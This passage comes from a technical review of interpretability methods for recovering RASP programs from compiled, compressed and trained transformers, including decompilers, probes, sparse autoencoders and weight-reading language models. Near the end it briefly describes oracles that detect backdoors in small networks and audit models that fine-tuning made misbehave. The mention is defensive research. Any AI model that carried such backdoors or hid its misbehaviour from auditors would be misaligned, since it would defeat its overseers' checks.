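- The matrices that read from the stream are the query, key and value matrices and the first feed-forward matrix. They become WᵀW_Q, WᵀW_K, WᵀW_V and WᵀW₁.
- The matrices that write to the stream are the heads' output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. They become W_O W and W₂W, and the second feed-forward bias becomes b₂W.

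If the stream shrinks from 40 dimensions to 20, a 40×30 first feed-forward matrix becomes 20×30. The compressed model looks like any other small transformer, so Baker could feed it to a decompiler in the same format as before.

The input embedding was an exception. Baker left compressing the inputs as a separate step and treated it as a question of how to represent the input. This could matter a great deal because in a freshly compiled model, every value has its own coordinate, so an entry's place in a matrix is a clue to which variable it concerns, whereas in a compressed model, the embedding is needed to tell which directions stand for letters and which for positions. Baker describes only attention and feed-forward matrices as inputs to the decompiler. If the decompiler didn't receive the compressed embedding, it could not have told some programs apart. For example, suppose there are five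 letters and five positions, and one program counts equal tokens while another counts equal indices. Swapping the rows of W for the letters with the rows for the positions would turn the compressed weights of one program into those of the other.

### Training the weights from scratch

A natural model has the same architecture as a compressed one, but training adjusts all its weights instead of W alone. Baker trained these models with the same loss as for compression, using the compiled model as the teacher.

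No weight in a natural model comes from the compiler, but the model is still much more constrained than an ordinarily trained one. In the histogram program, the attention layer must still output 1/(k + 1), and the feed-forward layer must still turn that into a count. Training determines only how each layer computes its output. For example, a feed-forward layer no longer needs one hidden unit for each pair of values and could spread the lookup over many units. The model also has the same number of layers, heads and hidden units as the compiled model, and these depend on the program.

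Compressing each model took about eight minutes on one processor core, so Baker's 150,000 compressed models required about 20,000 core hours. He saved three more versions of each by continuing to train it after it had converged, for 600,000 in total, but later judged that the extra versions varied too little to be useful. For the 71,000 natural models, he reports 5,000 core hours and an average of ten minutes each. At that rate, 5,000 hours would produce only 30,000 models. Either a figure is wrong or the 71,000 also include several versions of the same model.

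### The three results

| | Freshly compiled | Compressed | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token accuracy | 73.04% | 66.38% | 60.18% |
| Programs more than 50% correct | 95.4% | 87% | 88.9% |
| More than 60% correct | 81.1% | 63% | 43% |
| More than 70% correct | 58.41% | 38% | 8.4% |
| More than 80% correct | 32.61% | 16% | 1.0% |
| More than 90% correct | 13.27% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| Entirely correct | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
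| Networks in the dataset | About 900,000 | 150,000 | 71,000 |
| Parameters in the decompiler | 774 million | 377 million | 377 million |

Compression cut the share of programs that were more than 70% correct from 58% to 38%, and for natural models the share was only 8.4%. The share of entirely correct programs is less useful for measuring the effect of compression, because it was already close to zero for freshly compiled models.

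The scores for natural models also fall in a narrow range, with about four in five programs between 50% and 70% correct. Slightly more programs passed 50% than among the compressed models. A decompiler could produce this pattern by getting the predictable symbols right in nearly every program and few of the others. In Baker's seven-line sample program, the variable names, placeholders and operations alone make up 57% of the symbols, and the number and size of the layers reveal much about the operations.

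Baker was impressed that the decompiler did this well on natural models, and took it as a sign that transformers trained from different random starting points develop the same basic components. The evidence for this is thin, because the teacher supplied the target output for each layer and the architecture came from the program. To support the claim, he would need to show that accuracy falls when the decompiler receives the right architecture with the wrong weights.

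Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe in *Weight Oracles* how misleading a score can be without such a check. They trained a language model to predict a small transformer's output from its weights and an internal vector, and at one stage asked it to simulate a whole feed-forward layer in one step. Accuracy stopped rising at 45%. The layer only adds to the residual stream, so its input vector also bypasses it. A classifier that used this vector and ignored the feed-forward weights reached 45.1%, so the language model had apparently learned nothing from those weights.

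### Overfitting and the arbitrary basis

The decompilers for compressed models overfitted badly. A decompiler with 377 million parameters got worse on new examples almost from the beginning of training. Baker tried 125 million and then 42 million parameters, with the same result. Overfitting eased only at 10 million, and accuracy on new examples stayed about the same.

He then went back to 377 million parameters and made the training examples harder to memorise. He added random noise to the weights, eventually with a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the data, and randomly hid up to 30% of the input. The decompiler still overfitted until he also cut the learning rate to a tenth. This version reached the 66.38%. With the same settings, the decompiler overfitted again on natural models.

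Baker's explanation is that freshly compiled models share many patterns, while the randomness in training W makes every compressed model unique. The decompiler can then learn to recognise individual training examples instead of learning how weights relate to programs.

A short calculation supports him. Let R be any rotation of the compressed stream, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing W with WR leaves the compressed model's behaviour unchanged, because the model depends on W only through the product WWᵀ, and

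(WR)(WR)ᵀ = W R Rᵀ Wᵀ = WWᵀ.

The training loss is therefore the same for every rotation, and the random starting point largely determines which rotation a model learns. Two compressed versions of the same program can differ in nearly every weight that reads from or writes to the residual stream, even if their features overlap in exactly the same way. Baker's extra versions of each model probably helped so little because a model barely rotates once it has converged.

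This also suggests a better remedy than noise, which changes what a network computes. Baker could have randomly rotated each compressed model every time he trained the decompiler on it, producing as many new examples as he wanted with very little computation. Atkinson, who made equivalent copies of image classifiers by reordering their neurons, found that his weight-reader kept improving up to 400 copies per classifier. Kabra and colleagues avoid memorisation by training on a different target network at every step. Baker could not compress new models that quickly, because each took eight minutes.

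### Whether superposition explains the drop

The smaller datasets could account for the whole drop. In *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the decompiler he developed with Riesen, Thurnherr reports that a first run with 50,000 freshly compiled networks recovered about 15% of programs exactly, and a later run with about 550,000 recovered 30.6%. Other changes between the runs may have contributed to the increase, but superposition could not have, because none of these networks had any.

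Converting Thurnherr's exact recovery rates to error rates per symbol makes the two studies roughly comparable. If errors are independent and a typical program has 34 symbols, exact recovery of 30.6% corresponds to an error rate of 3.4% per symbol, and 15% to 5.4%. Thurnherr's decompiler therefore made about 1.6 times as many errors with one-eleventh of the data. Baker's compressed dataset had one-sixth as many networks as his compiled dataset, and the error rate was 1.25 times as high (34% instead of 27%). His natural dataset had about one-thirteenth as many, and the error rate was 1.5 times as high. If Baker's decompiler was about as sensitive to the amount of data as Thurnherr's, its error rate should have risen by about this much even without compression. The decompilers are too different for a precise prediction, but the seven-point difference between compiled and compressed models does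 not measure how much superposition reduces accuracy.

The smaller decompiler is a less likely cause. Accuracy on compressed models hardly changed as the decompiler grew from 10 million to 377 million parameters, so 774 million would probably not have helped much. The much lower learning rate may have mattered more, because it can stop a decompiler from learning useful patterns as well as from memorising examples.

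The arbitrary basis and dense weights of the compressed models could also lower accuracy, even without superposition. A rule such as "equal to" no longer appears as an identity block, so the decompiler has to recognise it from different numbers in each model.

Some of the compressed models may contain little superposition. In a result Baker calls typical, compressing and then expanding the residual stream leaves it nearly unchanged. If that model also had half the original D dimensions, this can't be true of all its features, because WWᵀ has rank at most D/2 and must either remove features or make them overlap. If WWᵀ looks like the identity matrix for the remaining features, most of the reduction in dimensions came from removing features.

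Discarding failed compressions probably had the opposite effect. When Baker trained W on a mixture of real tokens and random vectors, the models that did not agree completely with their originals kept a loss above 0.2 throughout training, well over his limit, so he may have discarded up to two in five models. Programs that need many features at once suffer the most interference and are probably hard to compress, so the decompiler's data may not have included the worst cases of superposition. The measured drop would then understate how large a drop superposition can cause.

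The scores also leave out functional equivalence, which compression might not affect. Functional equivalence was nearly three times as common as exact recovery in Thurnherr and Riesen's tests, so exact recovery rates of 0.4% and 0.3% are weak evidence of how often Baker's decompilers found a working program.

Baker was unsure whether the lower accuracy came from the noise that compression adds or from an unnoticed flaw in his complicated data pipeline. His results show that a decompiler can learn something from compressed models, since 38% of its programs were more than 70% correct. They do not show whether superposition made the task harder.

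### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would use the same programs throughout and prepare each one in several versions:

| Version | Residual stream | What a further loss of accuracy would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | All D dimensions, in Tracr's coordinates | Starting point for the comparison |
| Rotated | All D dimensions, in a random basis | The decompiler struggles with dense weights and unfamiliar coordinates |
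| Trimmed | Only the features the program uses, at right angles, in a random basis | The removed features had been helpful clues |
| Compressed in steps | Fewer dimensions than the program's features, in a random basis | The decompiler struggles with superposition |

The decompilers should all have the same size, settings and number of training networks, and each should receive the embedding as well as the layers. If compression fails for a program, the researcher should remove that program from every version, so that the compressed set isn't easier than the others. Training each decompiler several times would show how much accuracy varies by chance. A decompiler that sees only the architecture would provide a baseline.

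For the compressed versions, the researcher also has to measure the interference between features. Running the program on many inputs shows which features are active together, and the dot products between their rows of W give the strength of the interference. If superposition causes the errors, accuracy should fall as interference rises, even among networks with the same number of dimensions, and errors should cluster in the lines whose variables overlap most. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the cause were an unfamiliar basis.

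The computation would be manageable, since rotating and trimming need no training. At Baker's eight minutes per network, compressing 70,000 programs to three different sizes would take 28,000 core hours, not much more than he used for his compressed dataset. As a useful first step, Baker could have retrained his decompiler on random selections of 150,000 and 71,000 freshly compiled models, which would have required no new networks. If accuracy had fallen to about 66% and 60%, dataset size would have been enough to explain his results.

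In 2024, Thurnherr and Riesen suggested adapting their decompiler to compressed Tracr models, but no later published study appears to have trained a decompiler on such models or on InterpBench's. InterpBench's 86 models are far too few for training, but they could be used to test a decompiler on a different kind of network.

The closest recent work differs in its method, the networks it reads, or its output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers programs from small trained transformers by rewriting the transformer rather than using a trained decompiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), general-purpose language models turned a network's weights into equivalent code, but another language model had written that network and set only a few per cent of its weights. Kabra and colleagues' model reads dense weights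 from ordinary training, but it returns predictions and short answers, not programs.

### Decompilers that ignore irrelevant differences

A researcher can design a decompiler to give the same answer for all equivalent versions of a network, instead of showing it many of those versions. Baker knew of no suitable way to do this for transformers, and attention heads in particular seemed complicated.

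Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, worked out the equivalences for attention layers a year later. A head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, W_QK, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse changes nothing. The same holds for the value and output matrices, whose product is W_OV. Reordering the heads in a layer also changes nothing. Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only ways two sets of weights can define the same attention layer, under conditions that trained networks normally meet. One condition is that the products have the highest rank their shapes allow. Tracr's heads can violate it because Tracr pads smaller matrices with zeros, so compiled heads may have more equivalent forms.

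Tran and colleagues built a weight-reading network that respects these equivalences. In tests on more than 125,000 trained transformer checkpoints, it predicted how well they generalise. But their design works for only one architecture, while compiled transformers differ in their numbers of layers and heads.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by representing a transformer as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights on the connections. The network that reads this graph can handle transformers of any depth and width. It respects the equivalences within attention heads and ignores the order of the residual stream's coordinates. Its error was 25% lower than that of earlier graph methods when predicting the mixture of texts a language model had been trained on, and it halved the error in detecting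 which weights fine-tuning had changed. The researchers did not test program recovery.

One of the equivalences built into their network would harm a RASP decompiler. The network treats two language models as the same if they differ only in how the vocabulary is numbered. But a RASP program that compares tokens with "less than" depends on the order of the tokens, so a decompiler would have to keep track of which token is which.

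None of these designs handles an arbitrary rotation of the residual stream. Wolanowsky and colleagues allow its coordinates to be reordered but not mixed, and *CrossGMN* (2026), another graph-based design, keeps them fixed. This is partly because the usual form of layer normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation can change. Some language models use a simpler form, RMSNorm, that only rescales each vector. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that rotating the residual stream of such a model doesn't change its output if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream uses the same rotation.

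Because compiled models have no normalisation, a researcher can make the decompiler's input independent of the residual stream's basis by multiplying each matrix that writes to the stream by each later matrix that reads from it, and giving the decompiler the products. If W₂ writes to the stream in one feed-forward layer and W₁′ reads from it in a later one, a change of basis M turns their product into W₂M M⁻¹W₁′, which equals W₂W₁′. Products involving the embedding and attention matrices are also unchanged. The number of products grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, but compiled models are small enough to make this practical.

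In a compressed model, the product of the two feed-forward matrices is

W₂WWᵀW₁′ = W₂W₁′ + W₂(WWᵀ − I)W₁′,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the connection that the compiler created, and the second is the distortion from compression, including features that W has removed. The 3/2 and −3/4 in the three-letter histogram example come from products of this kind, and they are the same for every rotation of the compressed stream. A decompiler that received only such products would no longer have to cope with an arbitrary basis, and would see superposition as errors added to the original connections.

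## Reading program variables out of residual-stream activations

Baker's decompilers and Thurnherr and Riesen's work from a transformer's weights. An alternative is to run the transformer on many inputs and examine the residual stream. Recovering a program this way would require reading the value of every variable at every position, then inferring which operations computed each variable from the others. Most research on activations addresses only the first step, reading the values.

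In the histogram program, the stream holds the letters and the counts but not the selector that connects them. An interpreter could guess the selector from how the counts vary with the letters, but it would first need accurate values for both.

### Linear probes

A linear probe reads a feature from a residual stream vector h by computing w · h + b. The researcher collects vectors for which the feature's value is known and fits w and b to them. For a compiled model, the researcher gets these values by running the program.

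Superposition limits how accurately a probe can read a feature. With the three features from earlier, spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, a probe along the first feature's direction reads 1 if only that feature is active, 1/2 if one other is also active, and 0 if all three are. If the first feature is inactive, the probe reads 0, −1/2 or −1, depending on how many of the others are active. A threshold of 1/4 therefore gives the right answer unless all three features are active. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, the probe errs on one input in 8,000. If each is active half the time, it errs on one in eight, and no other probe could do better, because the vector is zero both when all three features are active and when none is.

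A threshold doesn't help with a numerical variable because its exact value matters, but the constant b sometimes helps. Suppose the first direction holds a running fraction of 1/3 and the other two represent the values "yes" and "no" of a single variable. Exactly one of those two is active at every position, so the interference is always −1/2, and setting b to 1/2 cancels it. If the two features belonged to different variables, the interference could be 0, −1/2 or −1, and no constant would correct it. A categorical variable with n values needs only n − 1 dimensions, because exactly one value is always active.

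Probes can work well even under heavy superposition. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some of the features are mutually exclusive, like the values of a categorical variable. They trained probes for the 4,096 most frequent features. On average, 98.0% of a probe's detections were correct, and it found 96.8% of the cases where its feature was active.

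These probes were trained on the variables' correct values. Without knowing the program, an interpreter has no such labels and doesn't know which variables to look for. A probe may also decode a variable before the network has computed it. In Lindner and colleagues' program for the running fraction of x's, a probe for *is_x* would already succeed on the embedding, because the direction for the letter x carries the same information.

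### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation vector a into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The entries of f are called latents, and the direction of each latent is its column in W_dec. The standard version is trained to minimise |a − â|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second favours having few active latents with small values. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest latents.

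If an SAE has found a network's features, each feature should have its own latent, which has the same direction and is active when the feature is. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines full recovery roughly this way, but allows the latents to be in a different order and allows extra latents that stay at zero. In an early toy experiment by the AI safety company Conjecture, a simple SAE recovered the features that had generated the data.

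However, an SAE's training objective can favour the wrong latents for a compiled program. Consider a stream that holds one of four letters and one of five positions, represented by nine orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE whose latent directions have length 1, as is usual, could reconstruct every stream vector with nine latents, one for each letter and each position. Two would be active at a time, each with the value 1, so the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. An SAE with 20 latents could instead use one for each combination of letter and position. The vector for a combination has length √2, so a single latent with the value √2 reconstructs it perfectly, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second SAE does better on the training objective, even though none of its latents represents a letter or a position on its own.

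An SAE can also make the opposite error and combine two directions in one latent. In the program for the running fraction, the directions for the letter x and *is_x* are always active together after the first feed-forward layer. One latent can reconstruct both, so separating them would not lower the loss of an SAE trained on that layer.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct vectors well also recover the features that generated them. They generated vectors from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For one of them, only three of the 3,200 features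 had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent features.

The results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the same conclusion. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The SAE type with the highest F1 reached about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for the probes, but it reconstructed the vectors poorly. The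 type with the best reconstruction, which picks its latents one after another, was among the worst at finding features. With more superposition, it got better at reconstruction and worse at finding features, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between features to fit the vectors.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that these percentages do not estimate a common recovery rate, because the tests use different data, SAEs and rules for matching latents to features. They do show that reconstruction should not be treated as a measure of recovery. Other common scores are not much better. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had important parts fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the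 model's behaviour, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead uses 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and line segments, each in its own small subspace. TopK SAEs captured the subspaces only within a limited range of sparsity settings, though outside that range further analysis could still recover the shapes. This matters for compressed programs because compression can move a variable's values onto a single line, as it seems to have done with the target positions in the sorting model. An SAE might divide that line among several latents, and anyone interpreting the latents would have to recognise that they belong to one variable.

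Lindner and colleagues suggested using dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, to reverse the superposition in compressed Tracr models. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) applied SAEs to four compiled programs, including reversing and sorting, and perfectly separated the attention components that belong to the program from the rest. But a component counted as part of the program if it wrote something non-trivial to the residual stream, so the task was mostly to tell active components from inactive ones. The models also had no superposition, and the method did not recover the programs' variables or rules.

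### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for a network's parts in its weights by splitting each weight matrix into many rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. These rank-one matrices must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. There can be more of them than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

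*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of the method and found the expected parts of three toy networks, with a small error. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. During training, a small auxiliary network predicts how much each piece matters for the current input. The method then shrinks the less important pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

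The researchers tested the new method on Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. In both, the pieces it found matched the true feature directions with an average cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were correct to within about 1%. The earlier method's pieces were about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted an identity matrix into the two-dimensional bottleneck, the new method correctly found five pieces for the features and two for the identity matrix.

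This is much better recovery than SAEs achieved in the tests above, but the networks are far smaller, and the method uses the weights. Its success on the toy network with 50 hidden units and 100 functions is harder to judge. The new method found 100 parts in the first matrix, one for each function, and treated the second matrix as a single part, whereas the earlier method had split the second matrix into 100. Bushnaq and colleagues think their new result is correct, but they were not sure beforehand what to expect. The network may also not compute in superposition, as *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* argues. A variant trained on the fourth power of the error may be a better test case, since *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that this variant does compute in superposition.

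In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They searched for the combination of pieces whose shrinking does the most damage, which is a stricter check than shrinking pieces at random. Many of the pieces they found in attention layers have recognisable roles and span several heads. Nobody knows the correct decomposition of this model, so we cannot tell from the result how much of it the method recovered.

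Compiled programs would be a good intermediate test, but no published study appears to have used them for this. In the histogram program, a successful decomposition should split the head's query and key matrices into pieces for individual letters. Each letter's query piece would connect only to that letter's key piece, and an interpreter could infer the rule EQ from this pattern.

### Tracr-injection

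Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained program variables into the residual stream of a pretrained language model. They wrote three RASP programs and compiled them with Tracr:

- The bracket program checks whether each type of bracket balances. Different types may cross, so "[(])" is correct.
- The counting program counts the x's in a string of x's and y's.
- The addition program adds two whole numbers of up to three digits.

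For each program, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2-large and, at the same time, trained a linear map from its residual stream to the smaller stream of the compiled model. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

L = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE penalises wrong answers to the task. L_ALG is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the mapped stream and the compiled model's stream, averaged over the compiled model's layers. L_KL keeps the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to those of the original GPT-2.

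The linear map reads only part of GPT-2's residual stream, so the model could have stored the variables there while using the rest to compute its answers. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto modified the residual stream during training. After the last layer that L_ALG covers, they kept the part of each vector that the map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another training example. Later layers then had to get information about the current example from the subspace that holds the variables.

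To decode a GPT-2 vector, the researcher first uses the linear map to convert it into the compiled model's coordinates, where every direction has a label. For each variable, the researcher then picks the value whose direction has the largest entry. For "[(])", the decoded difference between the number of opening and closing round brackets rises to 1 at "(" and returns to 0 at ")". A separate difference for square brackets returns to 0 at "]". Vergara-Browne and Soto give this example but don't report how often the decoded values are correct.

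They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning, which used L_CE and L_KL but neither L_ALG nor the replacement step. They also tested both on inputs unlike the training data:

| Test | Could the compiled model solve it? | Tracr-injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, as in training | Yes | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Brackets, last one missing | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, three times as long | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
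| Brackets, with a new type | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting, as in training | Yes | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting, only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting, z instead of y | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Counting, three times as long | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Addition, as in training | Yes | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition, carrying through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four digits | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
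| Addition, decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original GPT-2 got almost none of these tasks right. Its general abilities changed little after injection. Its perplexity on a collection of Shakespeare, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 569.7 before training and at most 572.4 after injection.

Vergara-Browne and Soto take the bracket results as a sign that the model is using a more symbolic mechanism, but the rest of the table makes this doubtful. The counting program ignores every character except x, so replacing y with z should make no difference. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%, so the model is clearly not running the program on those inputs. The model also did very well on longer strings and a new type of bracket, which the compiled model can't handle, so the injected program alone cannot explain this. The test with a missing bracket is weaker evidence than it looks, because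 the correct answer is always "no" and a model biased towards "no" would score well. The experiments used a single random seed.

To check whether the bracket model uses the injected variables, the researchers added noise to its residual stream. Noise along the directions that encode the answer did more damage than noise along the same number of random directions. This is evidence that the model uses the stored answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses intermediate variables such as the bracket counts. An interchange intervention on those counts would test this more directly.

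The main limitation for program recovery is that Vergara-Browne and Soto knew the program from the start. Training created the readable subspace and its decoding map together, with the compiled model as the target. The experiment shows that a language model's residual stream can hold a RASP program's variables in a linearly readable form alongside whatever else it represents, but not that an interpreter could find such a subspace afterwards. The researchers don't report fitting the same kind of map to the ordinarily fine-tuned models, which would have shown whether similar variables arise without injection.

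### From variables to operations

An interpreter that has read every variable correctly can look for operations that reproduce each one from those before it. Seeing the intermediate variables makes this search much easier. For example, suppose the four-line sorting program can use six comparison rules (equal, unequal, less than, at most, greater than and at least). With *tokens* and *indices* as inputs, there are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 possible selectors for computing *target_pos*. The last step can also use *target_pos*, so it has 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 possible selectors and three variables to aggregate, or 162 combinations. An interpreter that can see *target_pos* can check the two steps separately and has at most 24 + 162 = 186 candidates to try, while one that sees only the inputs and outputs may have to try 24 × 162 = 3,888.

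The search can end with several candidates, since different programs can produce identical activations. Superposition also causes reading errors, which make the operations harder to infer even if most values remain readable. In the histogram program, for example, comparing *indices* instead of *tokens* would give a count of 1 everywhere, which is wrong only for letters that occur more than once. If such letters fill 2% of the positions in the test inputs and the interpreter misreads 3% of the counts, it could easily choose the wrong rule.

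No published study appears to have gone from residual-stream activations alone to a RASP program under superposition. Other sources of evidence would supply much of what is missing:

| Further evidence | What it would add for the histogram program |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns | The two l's in "hello" attend to each other, to themselves and to the start token, which exposes the selector on that input |
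| Interventions | Changing the second stored l to an o lowers the first l's count to 1 and raises the final o's to 2, so the counts depend on the letters |
| Weights | W_QK contains the rule for every pair of letters, including pairs that no test input contains |

Interventions can also distinguish variables that programs with the same outputs use differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect an a followed by a b. One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines "the previous letter is a" with "the current letter is b". Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters. The study checks whether a pair of directions in the residual stream can account for how the output changes when part of the network is removed. It compares the correct pair with every wrong pair of labelled directions and with 500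 random pairs. For "the current letter is b", even the best random pair left an error of about 0.006, well above the 0.000001 threshold below which the study counts differences as ties. The test is sensitive, but the candidates included the correct directions, and the compiled models were uncompressed.

In a compressed model, an intervention on one variable can disturb others. If the direction for a letter lies 120 degrees from the direction for a feature of another variable, adding the letter lowers the reading of that feature by 1/2. A change in the output might then come from either variable. Researchers can reduce this problem by substituting only values that occur on real inputs and checking how the other variables' readings change.

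*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* proves that, under certain conditions, a GPT-2-style transformer has an equivalent program in a variant of RASP, and that a linear map can reconstruct the residual stream at each layer from the program's variables. The proof constructs the program from the transformer's weights, which avoids the need to infer a rule from examples. The linear map goes from variables to activations, so the theorem does not guarantee that an interpreter can recover the variables from the stream, where many of them may overlap.

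## Language models as readers of activations and weights

The decompilers built by Baker and by Thurnherr and Riesen started from random weights, so they had to learn from the same examples both what RASP programs look like and how to interpret a network. A pretrained language model can already write programs, and its training data probably includes much of the interpretability literature, including papers about Tracr. Researchers can fine-tune such a model to take activations or weights as input, or paste the weights into a prompt. Because of its prior knowledge, the model needs much less training. But that knowledge also biases it toward some answers before it processes any activations or weights, and those answers may be wrong for an unusual network.

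### Descriptions of activations

An Activation Oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations and a question as input and answer in ordinary language. An earlier project, LatentQA (2024), trained a model to do this, and Karvonen and colleagues (2025) extended the training to more diverse tasks. According to Kabra and colleagues, this diversity helped the oracles with unfamiliar questions. On auditing tasks, such as detecting that narrow fine-tuning had made a model misbehave more broadly, the best oracles matched other methods that use a model's internals.

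Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoders (2026) learn to explain activations without labelled answers. They work like sparse autoencoders but use text in place of the list of numbers, so the natural check is how closely the reconstruction matches the original vector.

Like a probe, an Activation Oracle can give the right value for a variable that the network hasn't computed yet. If it receives the vectors for "hello" from the compiled histogram program and answers that the letter l occurs twice, it may have read the letters and counted them itself. To test this, a researcher could replace the stored count with 1 and see whether the answer changes.

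An explanation can let a reader reconstruct a vector and still leave out the algorithm that computed it. For example, "the letter l, which occurs twice" is enough to reconstruct the final vector at that position, but it doesn't mention the selector that produced the count.

Even a description of the algorithm is harder to test than a program. "The network counts how often each letter occurs" is correct for the histogram program, but it leaves out how the network counts. A program gives a definite output for every input and has intermediate variables that a researcher can compare with the network's. To test a description this way, someone first has to turn it into a program, and they may fill its gaps with their own knowledge.

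In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of transformers by rebuilding the transformers from them. Their language model agents wrote the transformers' weights directly in code, without training, for four language tasks and 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then described the best transformer for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description and the task's name.

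All the rebuilt algorithmic models got every hidden test example right. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because the fresh session knew the task and could have solved it differently. Model size is more informative. Models rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the original, compared with 2,043 times as many for models built without one. The descriptions evidently conveyed a good deal about the design, though only interventions could show whether the original and rebuilt models take the same steps. These transformers were also written to be readable, often as direct translations of known algorithms, so they were much easier to describe than a compressed model would be.

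### Training a language model on weights

Kabra and colleagues' Weight Oracles are fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B. A learned linear layer turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as the model's token embeddings, and a label marks which matrix the row comes from. A matrix with 40 rows and 30 columns therefore takes up only 40 positions, far fewer than it would as text.

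The target networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings, which the oracle didn't receive. Each had an eight-dimensional residual stream, two attention heads and 16 hidden units, and had learned a random assignment of tokens to ten classes. The oracle's first task was to simulate these networks.

It began with multiplying a weight matrix by a vector. The simplest version of this task was to identify the largest of ten results. Accuracy on that version stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. Without the labels for the matrices, the oracle never learned the operation. It also failed to simulate a whole feed-forward layer in one pass, reaching 45% accuracy, which was no better than a classifier that ignored the layer's weights.

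Kabra and colleagues then split the simulation into five passes of the language model, each of which multiplies a vector by one weight matrix. Ordinary code does the rest, including the normalisation, the nonlinear function and the additions to the residual stream. This system reached 99.0% accuracy on networks it had not seen. The result shows that a language model can learn to use dense, unfamiliar weights, but the code that combined the passes supplied the structure of the computation. A decompiler has to work out that structure, or at least the rules and functions inside it. The target networks had no such rules or functions to recover, because a random assignment of tokens to classes has no short program.

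In a second phase, the oracle answered questions about the weights, such as whether a network had dead neurons. Kabra and colleagues trained it on networks with harmless abnormalities, then used its answers to detect backdoors. On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, a randomly chosen backdoored network got a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one 81% of the time. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered this to 73%, so skill at executing weights didn't transfer well to answering questions about them. The researchers think the oracle detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than their mechanism. They didn't test whether a smaller detector without pretraining would do as well, so it is unclear what the language model's prior knowledge contributed.

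### Reading weights without special training

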